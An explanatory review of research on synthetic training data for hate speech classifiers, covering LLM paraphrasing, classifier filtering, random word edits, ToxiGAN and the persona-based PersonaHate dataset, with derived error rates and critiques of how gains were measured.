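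*Rise and Pitfalls of Synthetic Data for Abusive Language Detection*, a doctoral thesis (Casula, 2024), adds a comparison with simple word edits, in which a program swaps, inserts or deletes words at random or replaces some with synonyms. A classifier trained on posts edited this way scored 0.531 on the tweets and 0.405 on *HateCheck*, barely better than one trained on the originals.

### Polite wording and changed labels

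Two researchers with experience of hate speech and model-written text read 3,500 texts. The first 500 were a mix of originals and paraphrases, and the researchers correctly identified which were which 88% of the time. Three quarters of the texts were paraphrases, so answering "a model" every time would have scored 75%. The paraphrases were often recognizable by their stilted politeness. For example, a model rewrote a crude complaint about queer feminism as a request to "kindly halt this conduct".

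The other 3,000 texts were paraphrases, 1,000 from each model, and half were based on hateful posts. Their grammar was almost always fine. Llama 2 refused the task or described the post instead of rewording it 14% of the time, compared with 11% for Mistral and 5% for Mixtral. The readers then labelled the paraphrases using the original collection's guidelines.

Almost half of the paraphrases had a different label from their originals. ChatGPT had failed about as often when reversing labels in the 2023 hate speech edits. Most of the changes were from hateful to harmless. Some were from harmless to hateful, often because the paraphrase lost the original's sarcasm. For example, one post mocked people who call it barbaric for brown people to defend their homes, but the paraphrase seriously called it savage. Other changes may just reflect disagreement between the new readers and the original annotators.

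"Almost half" overstates the label noise in the training data, because hateful posts made up half of the sample but only 26% of the collection. If, for example, 80% of the hateful posts and 15% of the harmless ones no longer fitted their labels, the noise would be 47.5% in the sample but about 32% in the training set. The true split could be different, but the noise was probably closer to a third than to a half. It was concentrated in the hateful class, where at least about half of the labels no longer fitted.

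The models also removed any mention of the group that the original was about in more than a third of the paraphrases. References to gender, race and sexuality disappeared most often, and references to religion and disability less often. When a post concerned more than one kind of group, such as black women, over half of the paraphrases mentioned only one kind or none. Developers who have balanced a collection across groups could lose that balance by paraphrasing it.

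To see how the vocabulary had changed, Casula and colleagues listed the ten words that best predicted the hateful label for each kind of group. Slurs and swear words dominated the lists for the original posts, but the lists for Mixtral's paraphrases contained no slurs. Mixtral's list for gender included "woman", "person", "individuals", "promiscuous" and "ignorant", and its list for sexuality began with "homosexual". Llama 2's lists contained "offensive", "derogatory" and "respectful", probably because its refusals and lectures had stayed in the data, labeled hateful.

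The models' paraphrases changed the link between a group's name and the hateful label, which paraphrasing should not in principle do. When the models dropped the group from a hateful post, its name appeared in fewer texts labelled hateful, which weakened the link. When they replaced a slur with "woman" or "homosexual", they added an ordinary identity term to a text labelled hateful, which strengthened it. Casula and colleagues warn that a classifier could learn to treat such words as signs of hate, but they did not measure how often their classifiers wrongly flagged harmless posts containing them.

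The researchers suspect that safety training made the models soften their language, and that this training focused on the most common targets of hate. But Mistral and Mixtral, which have no official safeguards, softened the posts too, so explicit safeguards can't be the whole cause. Machine-written text isn't always softened. *ToxiGAN* used a language model only to supply neutral texts as a reference point for a separate generator, whose output was about as toxic as the original data or more so. In *So let's replace this phrase with insult* (2025), newer models wrote insults but kept repeating the same ones. Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open model from 2025, used one swear word more than 15,000 times, over twice as often as the most common insult in the human data.

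### How classifier filtering removed the gain

Casula and colleagues also tried filtering the paraphrases with a classifier trained on the original posts. It removed 6,981 of Mixtral's 29,351 paraphrases, nearly all of them labelled "hateful". That was about nine in ten of the paraphrases with that label, and removing them cut the hateful share from 26% to 3%. The classifier removed very few of the paraphrases labelled harmless, even though the readers had found some hateful ones among them.

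Filtering almost certainly made the remaining labels more accurate, since so many of the discarded ones were wrong, but the out-of-domain gain disappeared. The classifier trained only on filtered paraphrases scored 0.525 on the tweets, close to the 0.507 for originals, and 0.364 on *HateCheck*, slightly below the originals' 0.386. When the training data also included the originals, filtering reduced the gain on *HateCheck* from 0.233 to 0.069.

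One reason is that every surviving paraphrase has the label the old classifier would have given it, so a new classifier trained on these paraphrases learns to copy the old one, including its mistakes. This also helps explain a result that surprised the researchers. Only 3% of the training texts were hateful, which would normally produce a classifier that flags very little, but this classifier did nearly as well in-domain as the one trained on the originals.

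The old classifier was trained on posts full of slurs and swear words, so the filter probably also removed some paraphrases that expressed hatred politely. Those paraphrases may have been the most useful ones.

Developers can filter generated data without losing most of their hateful examples if they replace what they discard. Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2021), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, generated new tweets with GPT-2 and used a classifier to reject about two thirds of the ones meant to be hateful. They generated enough to add equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets, up to 240,000 in all, and their classifiers improved on data from other sources. However, their original collections were 11% to 40% hateful, so the added data also raised the hateful share and may have made the classifiers more likely to flag any text, as in the GENES experiment.

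### Better scores from worse labels

Oddly, the paraphrases with the worst labels gave the best out-of-domain scores, partly because the scores for the originals were extremely low. A classifier that flags every case in *HateCheck* would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 2,563/3,728, or 69%, so its F1 for hateful cases would be 2 × 0.69 × 1/(0.69 + 1), or 0.81. Its F1 for harmless cases would be zero, because it never labels a case harmless. Its macro F1 would be about 0.41, which is higher than the 0.386 of the classifier trained on 30,132 human-written posts.

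That classifier almost certainly failed by flagging too little. In an earlier experiment, Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli (*Don't Augment, Rewrite?*, 2024) trained RoBERTa on a tenth of the same collection. The scores for each class imply that it caught only about 12% of the hateful cases in *HateCheck*. When a classifier misses this many hateful cases, almost any change that makes it flag more will raise its macro F1.

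But flagging more cases at random could not have raised the score to 0.665. A classifier that flags cases at random gets a macro F1 of at most 0.50, which it reaches when it flags 69% of them. The classifiers trained on paraphrases must therefore have been able to tell hateful cases from harmless ones to some extent. The macro F1 doesn't show whether they were any better at this than the classifier trained on originals, or just had a more suitable threshold.

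#### More varied wording, or different shortcuts

Casula and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may have introduced more varied wording, which would help a classifier cope with unfamiliar text. The classifiers may also have learned different shortcuts. Researchers often build hate speech collections by searching for keywords, and a classifier can learn to depend on them. Paraphrasing removes many of these keywords, so the classifier has to rely on something else, which might be another spurious feature.

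The evidence for more varied wording comes from the earlier experiment, in which Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli measured how far a text runs before its words start to repeat. This measure rose from 52 for the originals to about 65 for Llama 2's rewrites. The number of different words divided by the total number of words stayed at about 0.88. A ratio that high is possible only in short texts, because a large collection repeats common words thousands of times. The researchers must therefore have measured diversity within each text, so the result is weak evidence of diversity across the set.

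A set of model-written texts tends to be less varied than a set of human-written ones. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that as the amount of text grows, vocabulary grows much faster in human writing than in model writing, whichever model wrote it. Those texts were answers to instructions, not social media posts, but the word lists from the paraphrases fit the same pattern, with "individuals" and "person" appearing on Mixtral's list for every kind of group.

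Lack of variety can also harm training. In *So let's replace this phrase with insult*, models trained to remove toxicity from text did better with human data, which contained 390 different insults, than with synthetic data. The researchers attribute the difference to the synthetic data's narrower vocabulary. This makes variety a doubtful explanation for the gains from paraphrases, so different shortcuts are the more plausible of the two explanations.

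#### A greater readiness to flag

The wrong labels are another possible explanation. When a model softens a hateful post and the label stays the same, the classifier learns that mild disapproval counts as hate. Unlike random label noise, these errors mostly mark non-hateful posts as hateful. A softened post also keeps traces of the original, such as its topic and hostile attitude. If the classifier learns to recognise these traces, it will flag texts that the original annotators would have let through.

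The in-domain results fit this explanation. Casula and colleagues report macro F1 and the F1 for hateful posts. If 26% of the test posts were hateful, as in the whole collection, these two scores determine the error rates. The figures below are approximate because the published scores are rounded averages over five runs.

| Training data | Hateful posts caught | False positive rate | Share of all posts flagged |
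|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 71% | 9% | 25% |
| Mixtral paraphrases | 86% | 24% | 40% |
| Mixtral paraphrases, filtered | 71% | 10% | 26% |
| Originals and Mixtral paraphrases | 75% | 11% | 28% |

On the 3,524 test posts, the classifier trained on Mixtral's paraphrases caught about 135 more hateful posts than the one trained on originals, but it also wrongly flagged about 395 more harmless ones. Flagging more posts would help on the offensive tweets, because many posts that fall short of hate speech are still offensive. It would also raise the score on *HateCheck*, where 69% of cases are hateful.

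But a general tendency to flag more posts doesn't easily explain the score of the classifier trained on both originals and paraphrases. Its macro F1 on *HateCheck* was 0.619, yet in-domain it flagged only slightly more posts than the classifier trained on originals. Perhaps it became more likely to flag plainly worded texts. As Casula points out in the thesis, *HateCheck* mostly refers to groups by neutral names, while hateful posts in the original collection often use slurs. A classifier trained on both kinds of text could classify crude posts much as before and still learn from the paraphrases that hatred can be expressed in ordinary words. That would be a real improvement, provided it didn't also flag harmless sentences about the same groups.

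Experiments that report precision and recall separately confirm that synthetic data can raise F1 by making a classifier flag more texts. Wullach and colleagues trained BERT on four collections and tested it on a fifth, which consisted of tweets about immigrants and women. Adding texts generated by GPT-2 to the training data raised recall from 44% to 93% and lowered precision from 67% to 51%. F1 for hateful tweets rose from 0.53 to 0.66. But since about 40% of those tweets are hateful, the false positive rate must have risen from about 14% to 60%. Averaged over five test sets, precision fell for two of their three types of classifier.

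The trade-off is not always this severe. *Towards Hate Speech Detection at Large via Deep Generative Modeling* (2020), an earlier paper, also tested classifiers on datasets they had not been trained on. Adding generated hate speech to the training data nearly tripled recall on average, and precision rose by 3.5%. Merely lowering a classifier's threshold would usually have reduced precision.

Casula's thesis includes another test of the two explanations. One experiment trained RoBERTa on 500 original tweets, with or without extra texts from GPT-2. The extra texts raised its accuracy on direct threats in *HateCheck* from 38% to 65%, but lowered its accuracy on negated hate, such as a promise never to hurt women, from 76% to 46%. Repeating the original tweets instead of adding new texts changed accuracy even more, to 73% on threats and 34% on negated hate. Repeated tweets contain no new words,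 so more varied wording can't explain that change.

#### Which figures would decide

Telling the explanations apart would require each classifier's recall and false positive rate on the out-of-domain tests. Casula and colleagues report only macro F1 for those tests, and very different error rates can produce the same macro F1. The table compares simple rules and two hypothetical classifiers with real ones that Röttger and colleagues tested when they introduced *HateCheck*. SiftNinja was a commercial moderation tool, and BERT was trained on tweets, with extra weight given to the hateful ones.

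| Classifier | Hateful cases caught | False positive rate | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 0.41 |
| Flags 69% of cases at random | 69% | 69% | 0.50 |
| SiftNinja, January 2021 | 9% | 13% | 0.30 |
| BERT | 76% | 64% | 0.56 |
| Perspective, December 2020 | 90% | 52% | 0.70 |
| Invented classifier A | 65% | 25% | 0.67 |
| Invented classifier B | 80% | 47% | 0.67 |

The classifiers trained on Mistral's and Mixtral's paraphrases could have resembled either A or B. Classifier A flags about 290 of the 1,165 harmless cases, and B about 550. Perspective scored higher than both, but still flagged more than half of the harmless cases. BERT reached 0.56 without any synthetic data. This suggests that giving hateful posts extra weight might have achieved some of what the paraphrases did, although BERT learned from different tweets.

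As with the human edits, the fairest comparison would be to lower the threshold of the classifier trained on originals until both classifiers had the same false positive rate, and then see which caught more hateful cases. Results on the 315 neutral or friendly statements about groups in *HateCheck* would also show whether a classifier had learned to treat words such as "woman" as signs of hate.

### The smaller rewriting experiment

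Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli wanted to know whether model rewrites could replace collections of real posts, which platform rules and privacy law increasingly prevent researchers from sharing. They used 3,013 posts from the Measuring Hate Speech collection and 2,161 offensive and inoffensive tweets from Multi-Domain Agreement. They had Llama 2 Chat paraphrase each post at least nine times and rewrite it in more informal language at least nine times.

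The researchers filtered all the rewrites with a classifier and randomly picked one that passed for each post and style. Because each post had so many rewrites, most posts kept at least one. Even if every post lost from the Measuring Hate Speech set was hateful, the remaining data would have been about 8% hateful for paraphrases and 13% for informal rewrites, well above the 3% left after filtering Mixtral's single paraphrases. The filter may also explain why some slurs were still among the most telling words in these rewrites, since the old classifier would have been most likely to confirm rewrites that contained them.

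The table again gives macro F1 for RoBERTa. "Other collection" means the tweets for classifiers trained on the hate speech posts, and vice versa.

| Training data | In-domain | Other collection | *HateCheck* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech posts, originals | 0.791 | 0.540 | 0.338 |
| Hate speech posts, paraphrases | 0.787 | 0.629 | 0.351 |
| Hate speech posts, informal rewrites | 0.793 | 0.606 | 0.359 |
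| Offensive tweets, originals | 0.779 | 0.661 | 0.519 |
| Offensive tweets, paraphrases | 0.779 | 0.680 | 0.508 |
| Offensive tweets, informal rewrites | 0.783 | 0.684 | 0.470 |

Classifiers trained on rewrites performed almost as well in-domain as those trained on originals, which was the main aim. The rewrites also gave some privacy protection. Using a search engine, an annotator found about 60% of the original tweets that were still online by searching for their text, but none by searching for a rewrite. The classifiers trained on originals had up to ten passes through the data and those trained on rewrites had three, which does not obviously favour either side.

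Filtered paraphrases of the hate speech posts raised macro F1 on the out-of-domain dataset of offensive tweets by 0.089, about half the gain from Mixtral's unfiltered paraphrases. Nearly all of this came from the offensive class, where F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.42, compared with about 0.82 to 0.84 for inoffensive tweets. Filtering therefore doesn't always remove the benefit, at least when developers have several rewrites of each post to choose from.

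Training on rewritten hate speech posts barely helped on *HateCheck*. Based on rates calculated from the published scores, the classifier trained on the original posts caught about 12% of hateful cases and wrongly flagged about 10% of harmless ones. With rewrites, it caught 14% to 16% and wrongly flagged 12% to 14%. It was no better at telling hateful cases from harmless ones, and its macro F1 rose only because it flagged slightly more of both.

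Rewriting the offensive tweets gave small gains on the hate speech posts but lowered the scores on *HateCheck*. The originals were already evenly split between the two labels, and the classifier trained on them was much more likely to flag posts. It caught about 46% of the hateful cases in *HateCheck* and wrongly flagged about 34% of the harmless ones. The classifier trained with informal rewrites caught only 37% of the hateful cases and still wrongly flagged 31% of the harmless ones.

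## Language models against simple word edits for rarely covered groups

A language model can write extra posts for groups that hate speech collections rarely cover, such as disabled people. Randomly editing words in existing posts takes much less compute. *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness* (Casula and Tonelli, 2025) compared the two methods, starting from 1,000 human posts. The best generated text worked about as well as random word edits in-domain, but much worse on *HateCheck*.

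### Repeating posts and editing words

The simplest way to enlarge a training set is oversampling, or repeating posts already in it. The classifier trains more on the same texts but sees no new ones.

*EDA* (Easy Data Augmentation; Wei and Zou, 2019) proposes four random edits that need no language model. They replace some words with synonyms, insert a synonym of one of the words at a random place, swap pairs of words, or delete words. In one example, the original sentence is "A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life". Replacement changes "sad" to "lamentable", insertion adds "funniness" in the middle, and deletion drops "comedy", "played" and "back". The edited sentence keeps the original label and doesn't have to read well.

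On five tasks, such as classifying reviews, these edits raised the average accuracy of small neural networks by 3.0 points with 500 training sentences and 0.8 points with the full training sets. Changing about 10% of the words worked best. Wei and Zou expected little benefit for classifiers built on pretrained models such as BERT. *Can We Achieve More with Less?* (2020), which applied the method to toxic comments, explains that random deletion stops a classifier from memorising specific patterns in a small dataset.

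Random edits can also make a label wrong. A program that deletes each word with a probability of 10% will remove the "never" from a promise never to hurt women one time in ten. Wei and Zou checked for such damage by plotting a classifier's internal representations of the sentences, and found that the edited sentences landed close to their originals. This check could miss the error, though, because a sentence that has lost its "never" might also land close to its original.

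### Six generators and 1,000 posts

Casula and Tonelli took their 1,000 posts from the Measuring Hate Speech collection, also used in the paraphrasing experiments. They repeated their experiments with five random samples. The collection's annotators recorded whether each post was about race, religion, origin, gender, sexuality, age or disability, even when the post was harmless.

The six generators were basic and instruction-trained versions of three models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, from 2024, and the older, smaller OPT and T5. The researchers either trained a generator further on the 1,000 posts (fine-tuning) or gave it three example posts in the prompt (few-shot prompting). They also either named a target group in the instruction or left it out, which made 24 setups in total. When they named groups, they asked for equal numbers of texts about all seven.

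Each setup produced 100,000 texts, half of them meant to be hateful. The researchers then filtered the texts with a DeBERTa classifier trained on the 1,000 originals and kept up to 15,000 per label. Some setups yielded far fewer. Only about 300 of the 50,000 texts that Flan-T5 wrote as hateful from few-shot prompts passed the filter.

For comparison, the researchers made 30,000 texts with random word edits, 7,500 with each operation. They made another training set by repeating the original posts until there were 31,000. They trained a DeBERTa classifier on each set.

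### Results by group

Without extra data, F1 for hateful posts was 0.652. Word edits raised it to 0.714, and the best generated text to 0.709. The table breaks this score down by group, and its last column gives the best of the 24 setups for each group.

| Group | Originals only | Repetition | Word edits | Best generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.635 | 0.652 | 0.687 | 0.682 |
| Race | 0.696 | 0.740 | 0.771 | 0.768 |
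| Origin | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.582 | 0.578 |
| Sexuality | 0.756 | 0.787 | 0.806 | 0.801 |
| Religion | 0.485 | 0.571 | 0.601 | 0.589 |
| Disability | 0.698 | 0.732 | 0.799 | 0.791 |
| Age | 0.545 | 0.555 | 0.589 | 0.620 |

Word edits scored higher than generated text for every group except age. The margins were only 0.003 to 0.012, but the comparison favored generated text by using the best of its 24 setups for each group. This selection also exaggerates the result for age. The two methods were about level there, with 14 of the 24 setups scoring above word edits and ten below.

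Extra data of either kind helped the weakest groups most, but large differences between groups remained. The gap between the best and worst group was 0.27 with originals only and 0.22 with either word edits or the strongest Llama setup. A shortage of posts can't fully explain these differences, because posts about disability were rare and the classifier still did fairly well on them. Casula and Tonelli suggest that origin and religion are harder because each covers many groups, and people insult each group differently. Data about other groups may also help. On 12 weak groups, Zhang and colleagues got an average F1 of 79.9% by training on all 34 of their groups and 55.6% by training on each weak group alone, though the wider set was more than 30 times as large.

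#### More hateful posts caught, more false alarms

The best generated text scored very slightly higher than word edits on macro F1, at 0.801 against 0.799. As with the paraphrases, the approximate error rates below are derived from the two scores, assuming that 26% of the test posts were hateful.

| Training data | F1, hateful posts | Macro F1 | Hateful posts caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
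| Originals only | 0.652 | 0.773 | 59% | 8% |
| Word edits | 0.714 | 0.799 | 80% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1, few-shot, group named | 0.701 | 0.801 | 68% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, few-shot, no group named | 0.709 | 0.796 | 79% | 15% |

On 1,000 typical posts from the collection, the classifier trained with word edits would catch about 32 more hateful posts than the one trained with the first Llama setup, but it would also wrongly flag about 48 more harmless ones. A developer might prefer either classifier. The researchers did not vary the thresholds, so the comparison doesn't show which one better distinguishes hateful posts from harmless ones.

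#### The wide gap on HateCheck

The next table gives F1 for the hateful cases in *HateCheck*, again with the best of the 24 setups in the last column.

| Group | Originals only | Word edits | Best generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.142 | 0.400 | 0.297 |
| Trans people | 0.101 | 0.485 | 0.240 |
| Gay people | 0.252 | 0.590 | 0.424 |
| Black people | 0.216 | 0.643 | 0.457 |
| Disabled people | 0.113 | 0.463 | 0.276 |
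| Muslims | 0.147 | 0.546 | 0.419 |
| Immigrants | 0.109 | 0.420 | 0.287 |

All of these scores are low. At any plausible precision, an F1 of 0.101 means the classifier caught only about 5% of the hateful cases about trans people. The best generated text raised that to about 14%, and word edits to about a third. A classifier that flagged every case would score above 0.8. Casula and Tonelli don't report false positive rates here, so word edits could again be ahead partly because they led the classifier to flag more cases of every kind, hateful or not.

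Readiness to flag posts probably doesn't explain the whole lead of the classifier trained on word edits. The Llama Instruct setup in the error-rate table flagged in-domain posts about as readily, yet it scored only 0.195 on the cases about trans people.

### How much repetition achieves

Repetition alone produced much of the improvement for the weakest groups. It raised F1 for religion by 0.086, compared with 0.116 for word edits. It also beat 22 of the 24 generation setups on origin and 19 on religion. These counts could be off by one, because the group scores of one setup duplicate those of another, apparently by mistake. The overall F1 for repetition, 0.653, may also be a mistake, since it is hard to reconcile with gains in all seven groups when nearly every post in the collection is about at least one of them.

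Repeated posts contain nothing new, so their benefit must come from longer training. The classifier trained on originals made five passes over 1,000 posts, so it processed 5,000 posts, counting repeats. The classifiers trained on word edits or generated text made up to three passes over as many as 31,000 texts, or up to 93,000 by the same count. In a comparison with the first classifier alone, gains from longer training would therefore look like benefits of generated text.

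An earlier experiment showed how strong the repetition baseline is. In *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection*, Casula and Tonelli (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 500 or 2,000 human posts from each of four collections, then added 2,000 generated posts to the training data. They tried four ways of specifying the label for GPT-2's posts and tested each RoBERTa classifier on all four collections. With 500 human posts, repetition matched or beat the best of the four methods in 11 of the 16 combinations of training and test data. For example, a classifier trained on 500 tweets about politics and Covid-19 had a macro F1 of 0.655 on test data from the same collection. Generated posts raised it to between 0.692 and 0.716, and repetition raised it to 0.725. With 2,000 human posts, neither generated posts nor repetition made much difference.

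The researchers concluded that generated data were unreliable and advised against using them for this task. They suspect that repetition works because it strengthens obvious signs of offensiveness that different collections share, such as particular swear words. Generated posts seem to strengthen such signs too. In one collection, a swear word ranked about 10,200th among the most informative signs of offensiveness in the human posts and fourth in the generated ones. Identity terms such as "gay" and "woman" also became stronger signs in several setups.

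On *HateCheck*, this showed up as errors on harmless uses of slurs. After training on 500 posts from one collection, the classifier correctly allowed 34% of cases where people use a slur for their own group in a friendly way. Repetition lowered that to 23% and generated posts to between 17% and 29%, so neither method taught the classifier to pay attention to context.

### Realistic texts were not more useful in-domain

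Two annotators with a background in linguistics read 1,120 generated texts that had passed the filter, 70 from each of the 16 setups in an earlier version of the study, *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024). They recorded whether each text had the right label, whether it was about the requested group, and whether a person could plausibly have written it. The 2025 version also includes ratings for the eight Llama setups.

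Naming a group in the instruction usually gave more realistic texts and more accurate labels. Fine-tuned OPT wrote only nonsense when no group was named, but when one was, 66% of its texts were realistic and 93% had the right label. However, the generators often failed to write about the named group, much as the paraphrasing models often dropped it. Only 36% to 72% of the texts were about that group, excluding one T5 setup that wrote only nonsense.

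These ratings did not predict how well the classifiers would do in-domain. The basic Llama model, fine-tuned with the group named, produced the most realistic texts. Of these, 89% were realistic and 98% had the right label, but the classifier trained on them had a macro F1 of 0.778, barely above the 0.773 for the original data alone. T5, with few-shot prompts and no group named, produced no realistic texts, but the classifier trained on its texts scored 0.798.

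Realism mattered more on *HateCheck*. In six of the 24 setups, fewer than half of the texts were realistic. The table compares the average scores of those six setups with those of the other 18.

| Setups | Macro F1, in-domain | F1, *HateCheck* cases about trans people |
|---|---|---|
| Six with mostly unrealistic texts | 0.789 | 0.09 |
| Eighteen with mostly realistic texts | 0.788 | 0.18 |
| Originals only | 0.773 | 0.10 |

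Nonsense text improved in-domain scores as much as realistic text did, which suggests that those gains depended little on the texts' meaning. Only realistic text improved scores on the cases about trans people. Naming the group also raised scores on those cases in 10 of 12 comparisons, but it raised in-domain macro F1 in only four. Once most texts were realistic, further realism made no visible difference on either test.

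### Why word edits did better

Casula and Tonelli suggest that generated text introduces noise, while small changes to real posts make a classifier more robust. Wrong labels can't be the main problem, because the setup with the most accurate labels produced one of the worst classifiers. Generated text may still add other kinds of noise, such as texts unlike anything people post.

Another possible explanation is a lack of variety. A model fine-tuned on 1,000 posts may write the same few kinds of post thousands of times, and the researchers report no measure of diversity that would rule this out. But word edits add hardly any variety. Every hateful text in the word-edit training set was an edited version of one of about 260 hateful posts, with an average of nearly 60 versions of each.

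The filter is a more likely cause. It was the same kind of classifier, trained on the same 1,000 posts, as the one in the "originals only" columns, which caught only about 5% of the hateful *HateCheck* cases about trans people. If a generator wrote a plainly worded hateful sentence about them, the filter would probably have thrown it out. The sentences that got through were ones the old classifier could already recognise, as with the filtered paraphrases. The researchers describe no such filter for the word edits, so that set could keep posts that the old classifier got wrong and give the new classifier many chances to learn from them.

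Word edits also gave the new classifier equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, while only 26% of the originals were hateful. This balance could explain part of the advantage over repetition, which presumably kept the original proportions. It can't explain the result alone, since several of the generated sets had the same balance and did badly on *HateCheck*. To separate these causes, researchers would need to train classifiers on unfiltered generated text, on filtered word edits, and on repeated posts with balanced labels, and test each classifier on *HateCheck*.

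The size of the original set matters too. In Casula's thesis, word edits of about 30,000 posts gave almost no gain on *HateCheck*. Such edits seem to help a classifier learn more from a small number of posts, which is less useful when it already has 30,000 real ones.

In 2024 Casula and Tonelli also tried replacing half of the word edits with generated text. The best of these mixtures, which used fine-tuned T5 with the group named, raised F1 for hateful posts from 0.714 to 0.722. Another, which used fine-tuned OPT, raised F1 on the cases about trans people from 0.485 to 0.526. Only six of the 16 mixtures beat word edits alone on overall F1, and only one did on the cases about trans people, so the results are less encouraging than the researchers' conclusion that combining the methods tends to work best.

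Language models may have an advantage when there are even fewer originals. Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024), in *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, trained classifiers 267,300 times on news, sentiment and intent data. Paraphrases by GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 clearly beat inserting words with BERT only when there were about 5 to 20 originals per label. Every paraphrase the researchers checked kept its label, so language models added little with more originals even without the softening that spoils paraphrases of hate speech. Casula and Tonelli's 1,000 posts included around 260 hateful ones, well above that range, but far fewer about the rarest groups.

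### Generating toxic text without prompting for it

*ToxiGAN* (2026) doesn't ask language models for hateful text, which avoids their refusals and softened output. Its name refers to generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to write texts that a second model, the discriminator, can't tell from real ones.

*ToxiGAN* trains a small generator for each class of toxic text, such as racism or sexism. A language model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, writes only neutral texts, based on real neutral posts. Training then alternates between two steps, each of which adjusts the generator to reduce a different quantity:

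- **Toxicity step:** max cos(Φ(g), Φ(x)), over all neutral texts x in a small pool
- **Authenticity step:** 1 − Dᵢ(g)

Here g is a generated text and Φ turns a text into a vector that represents its meaning. The first step moves g away from the neutral text it most resembles. That alone wouldn't make g toxic, since gibberish or a post on an unusual topic is also far from neutral posts. The second step makes g look more like real examples of toxic class i by reducing 1 − Dᵢ(g), where Dᵢ(g) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that g is a real text of that class.

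The researchers tested the method on four collections, one each from Twitter, Discord and Reddit, and one combining Twitter and Gab. They kept half of each training set and filled the other half with extra texts. The methods they compared it with included back-translation, which paraphrases a text by machine-translating it into another language and back, and paraphrasing with a small T5 model. The table gives macro F1 in percent, averaged over the four collections, for two types of classifier.

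| Extra training texts | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| Repetition | 53.6 | 55.6 |
| Easy Data Augmentation | 54.4 | 56.4 |
| Back-translation | 54.7 | 56.3 |
| T5 paraphrases | 54.0 | 56.5 |
| Mistral 7B, few-shot | 54.8 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.2, prompted | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, prompted | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 53.2 | 55.6 |
| *ToxiGAN* | 55.2 | 57.3 |
| Real toxic texts | 54.8 | 57.6 |

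*ToxiGAN* gained about two points over training with no extra data and had the highest average of the synthetic methods. Without the neutral texts and the toxicity step, its averages fell to 53.3 and 55.8, so the gain depended on them. But even real toxic texts added only 1.6 to 2.4 points, and many of the differences in the table are too small to rank the methods with confidence.

Mistral did about as well as the best simple methods, but the other prompted models were less consistent. With BERT, GPT-4o's texts raised macro F1 on the Twitter collection from 74.8 to 77.6 but lowered it on the Twitter and Gab collection from 41.6 to 38.4. The second collection has separate classes for hate about race, religion, and gender or sex, and F1 averaged over its hateful classes fell from 34.6 to 29.3. *ToxiGAN* raised the same average to 36.9, but the paper doesn't give scores for each class, so it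 is unclear whether the rarest groups benefited. The tests were also only in-domain, where Casula and Tonelli found that even nonsense could help. The printed examples of *ToxiGAN*'s output are barely coherent. The researchers see this as a strength, because real abuse is often ungrammatical and language models tend to tidy it up.

Word edits took by far the least time. Easy Data Augmentation produced 16,000 texts in about half a minute, while back-translation took nearly five hours. GPT-4o took 21 hours and cost $44. *ToxiGAN* needed almost 13 hours of training, after which it could write 16,000 texts in about a minute.

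## Hate speech data generated from personas

When Casula and Tonelli expanded a set of 1,000 human posts, random word edits worked about as well as the best generated text. *PersonaHate*, from November 2026, is much larger and is the strongest recent case for synthetic data. Zhang and colleagues had eight language models write 791,283 texts about 34 identity groups, each in the voice of an invented speaker, or persona. Classifiers trained on a balanced selection of 67,452 texts did nearly as well on human posts as classifiers trained on human data, and better on model-written posts, but the experiments don't show that the personas were the reason.

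### Collecting and choosing personas

A model given the same request many times tends to give similar answers, but the researchers expected that changing the speaker would change the vocabulary, tone and arguments. They took most of their personas from /pol/, a politics board on the website 4chan that is notorious for extreme views. They selected long posts from 2016 to 2019 that Perspective had scored above 0.7 as attacks on someone's identity. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then described the kind of person who would write each post. After removing near duplicates, the researchers had 257,473 descriptions. They added 200,000 more from PersonaHub, a public collection of model-written personas with ordinary jobs and interests.

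The training data did not include the posts themselves. Perspective's scores are imperfect, so some of the supposedly hateful personas are merely angry. One, for example, comes from a complaint that left-wing people admire rich actors.

From these 457,000 personas, the researchers chose 2,285 by farthest point sampling. This method starts with a random persona and repeatedly adds the one that is farthest from everything chosen so far:

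next persona = argmax over i ∉ S of [ min over j ∈ S of (1 − eᵢ · eⱼ) ]

S is the set of personas already chosen, and eᵢ is a unit vector that represents persona i. The dot product eᵢ · eⱼ is the cosine similarity of personas i and j, so 1 − eᵢ · eⱼ is their cosine distance. The inner minimum is the distance from a candidate to its nearest chosen persona, and the outer maximum selects the candidate for which that distance is largest.

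Suppose there are three personas: a veteran who resents immigrants (A), another veteran with nearly the same views (B), and a primary school teacher (C). If their vectors lie in a plane at 0°, 20° and 90°, the distance is 0.06 between A and B, 1 between A and C, and 0.66 between B and C. Starting from A, the method picks C next. B would come last, with a score of 0.06, because it is close to A. Choosing two of the three at random would pick both veterans one time in three.

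The average distance between a chosen persona and its nearest chosen neighbour was 0.42 with farthest point sampling, compared with 0.31 with random selection. An increase is expected, because the method selects personas that are far apart. It also tends to select unusual personas, which may not resemble the people who post most of the hate speech on a real site.

Each model then received 155,380 requests for a few sentences in a persona's voice, one request for every combination of persona, group and attitude (favourable or unfavourable). Asking for both attitudes gives each hostile text a loose counterpart with the same speaker and group, somewhat like a counterfactual example. The models complied with 64% of requests overall, ranging from 12% for Claude 3 Haiku to 99% for Llama 3.1 8B. Generation took about $120 in fees and 40 hours of GPU time, excluding labelling.

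### Labels from six model judges

A request for an unfavourable view does not always produce hate speech, so the researchers did not use the requested attitude as the label. Instead, six judges classified every text: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 2 9B, OpenAI's moderation tool and Meta's Llama Guard 3. A text counted as hateful if at least four judges classified it as hateful, and only 13.9% of the texts met this threshold.

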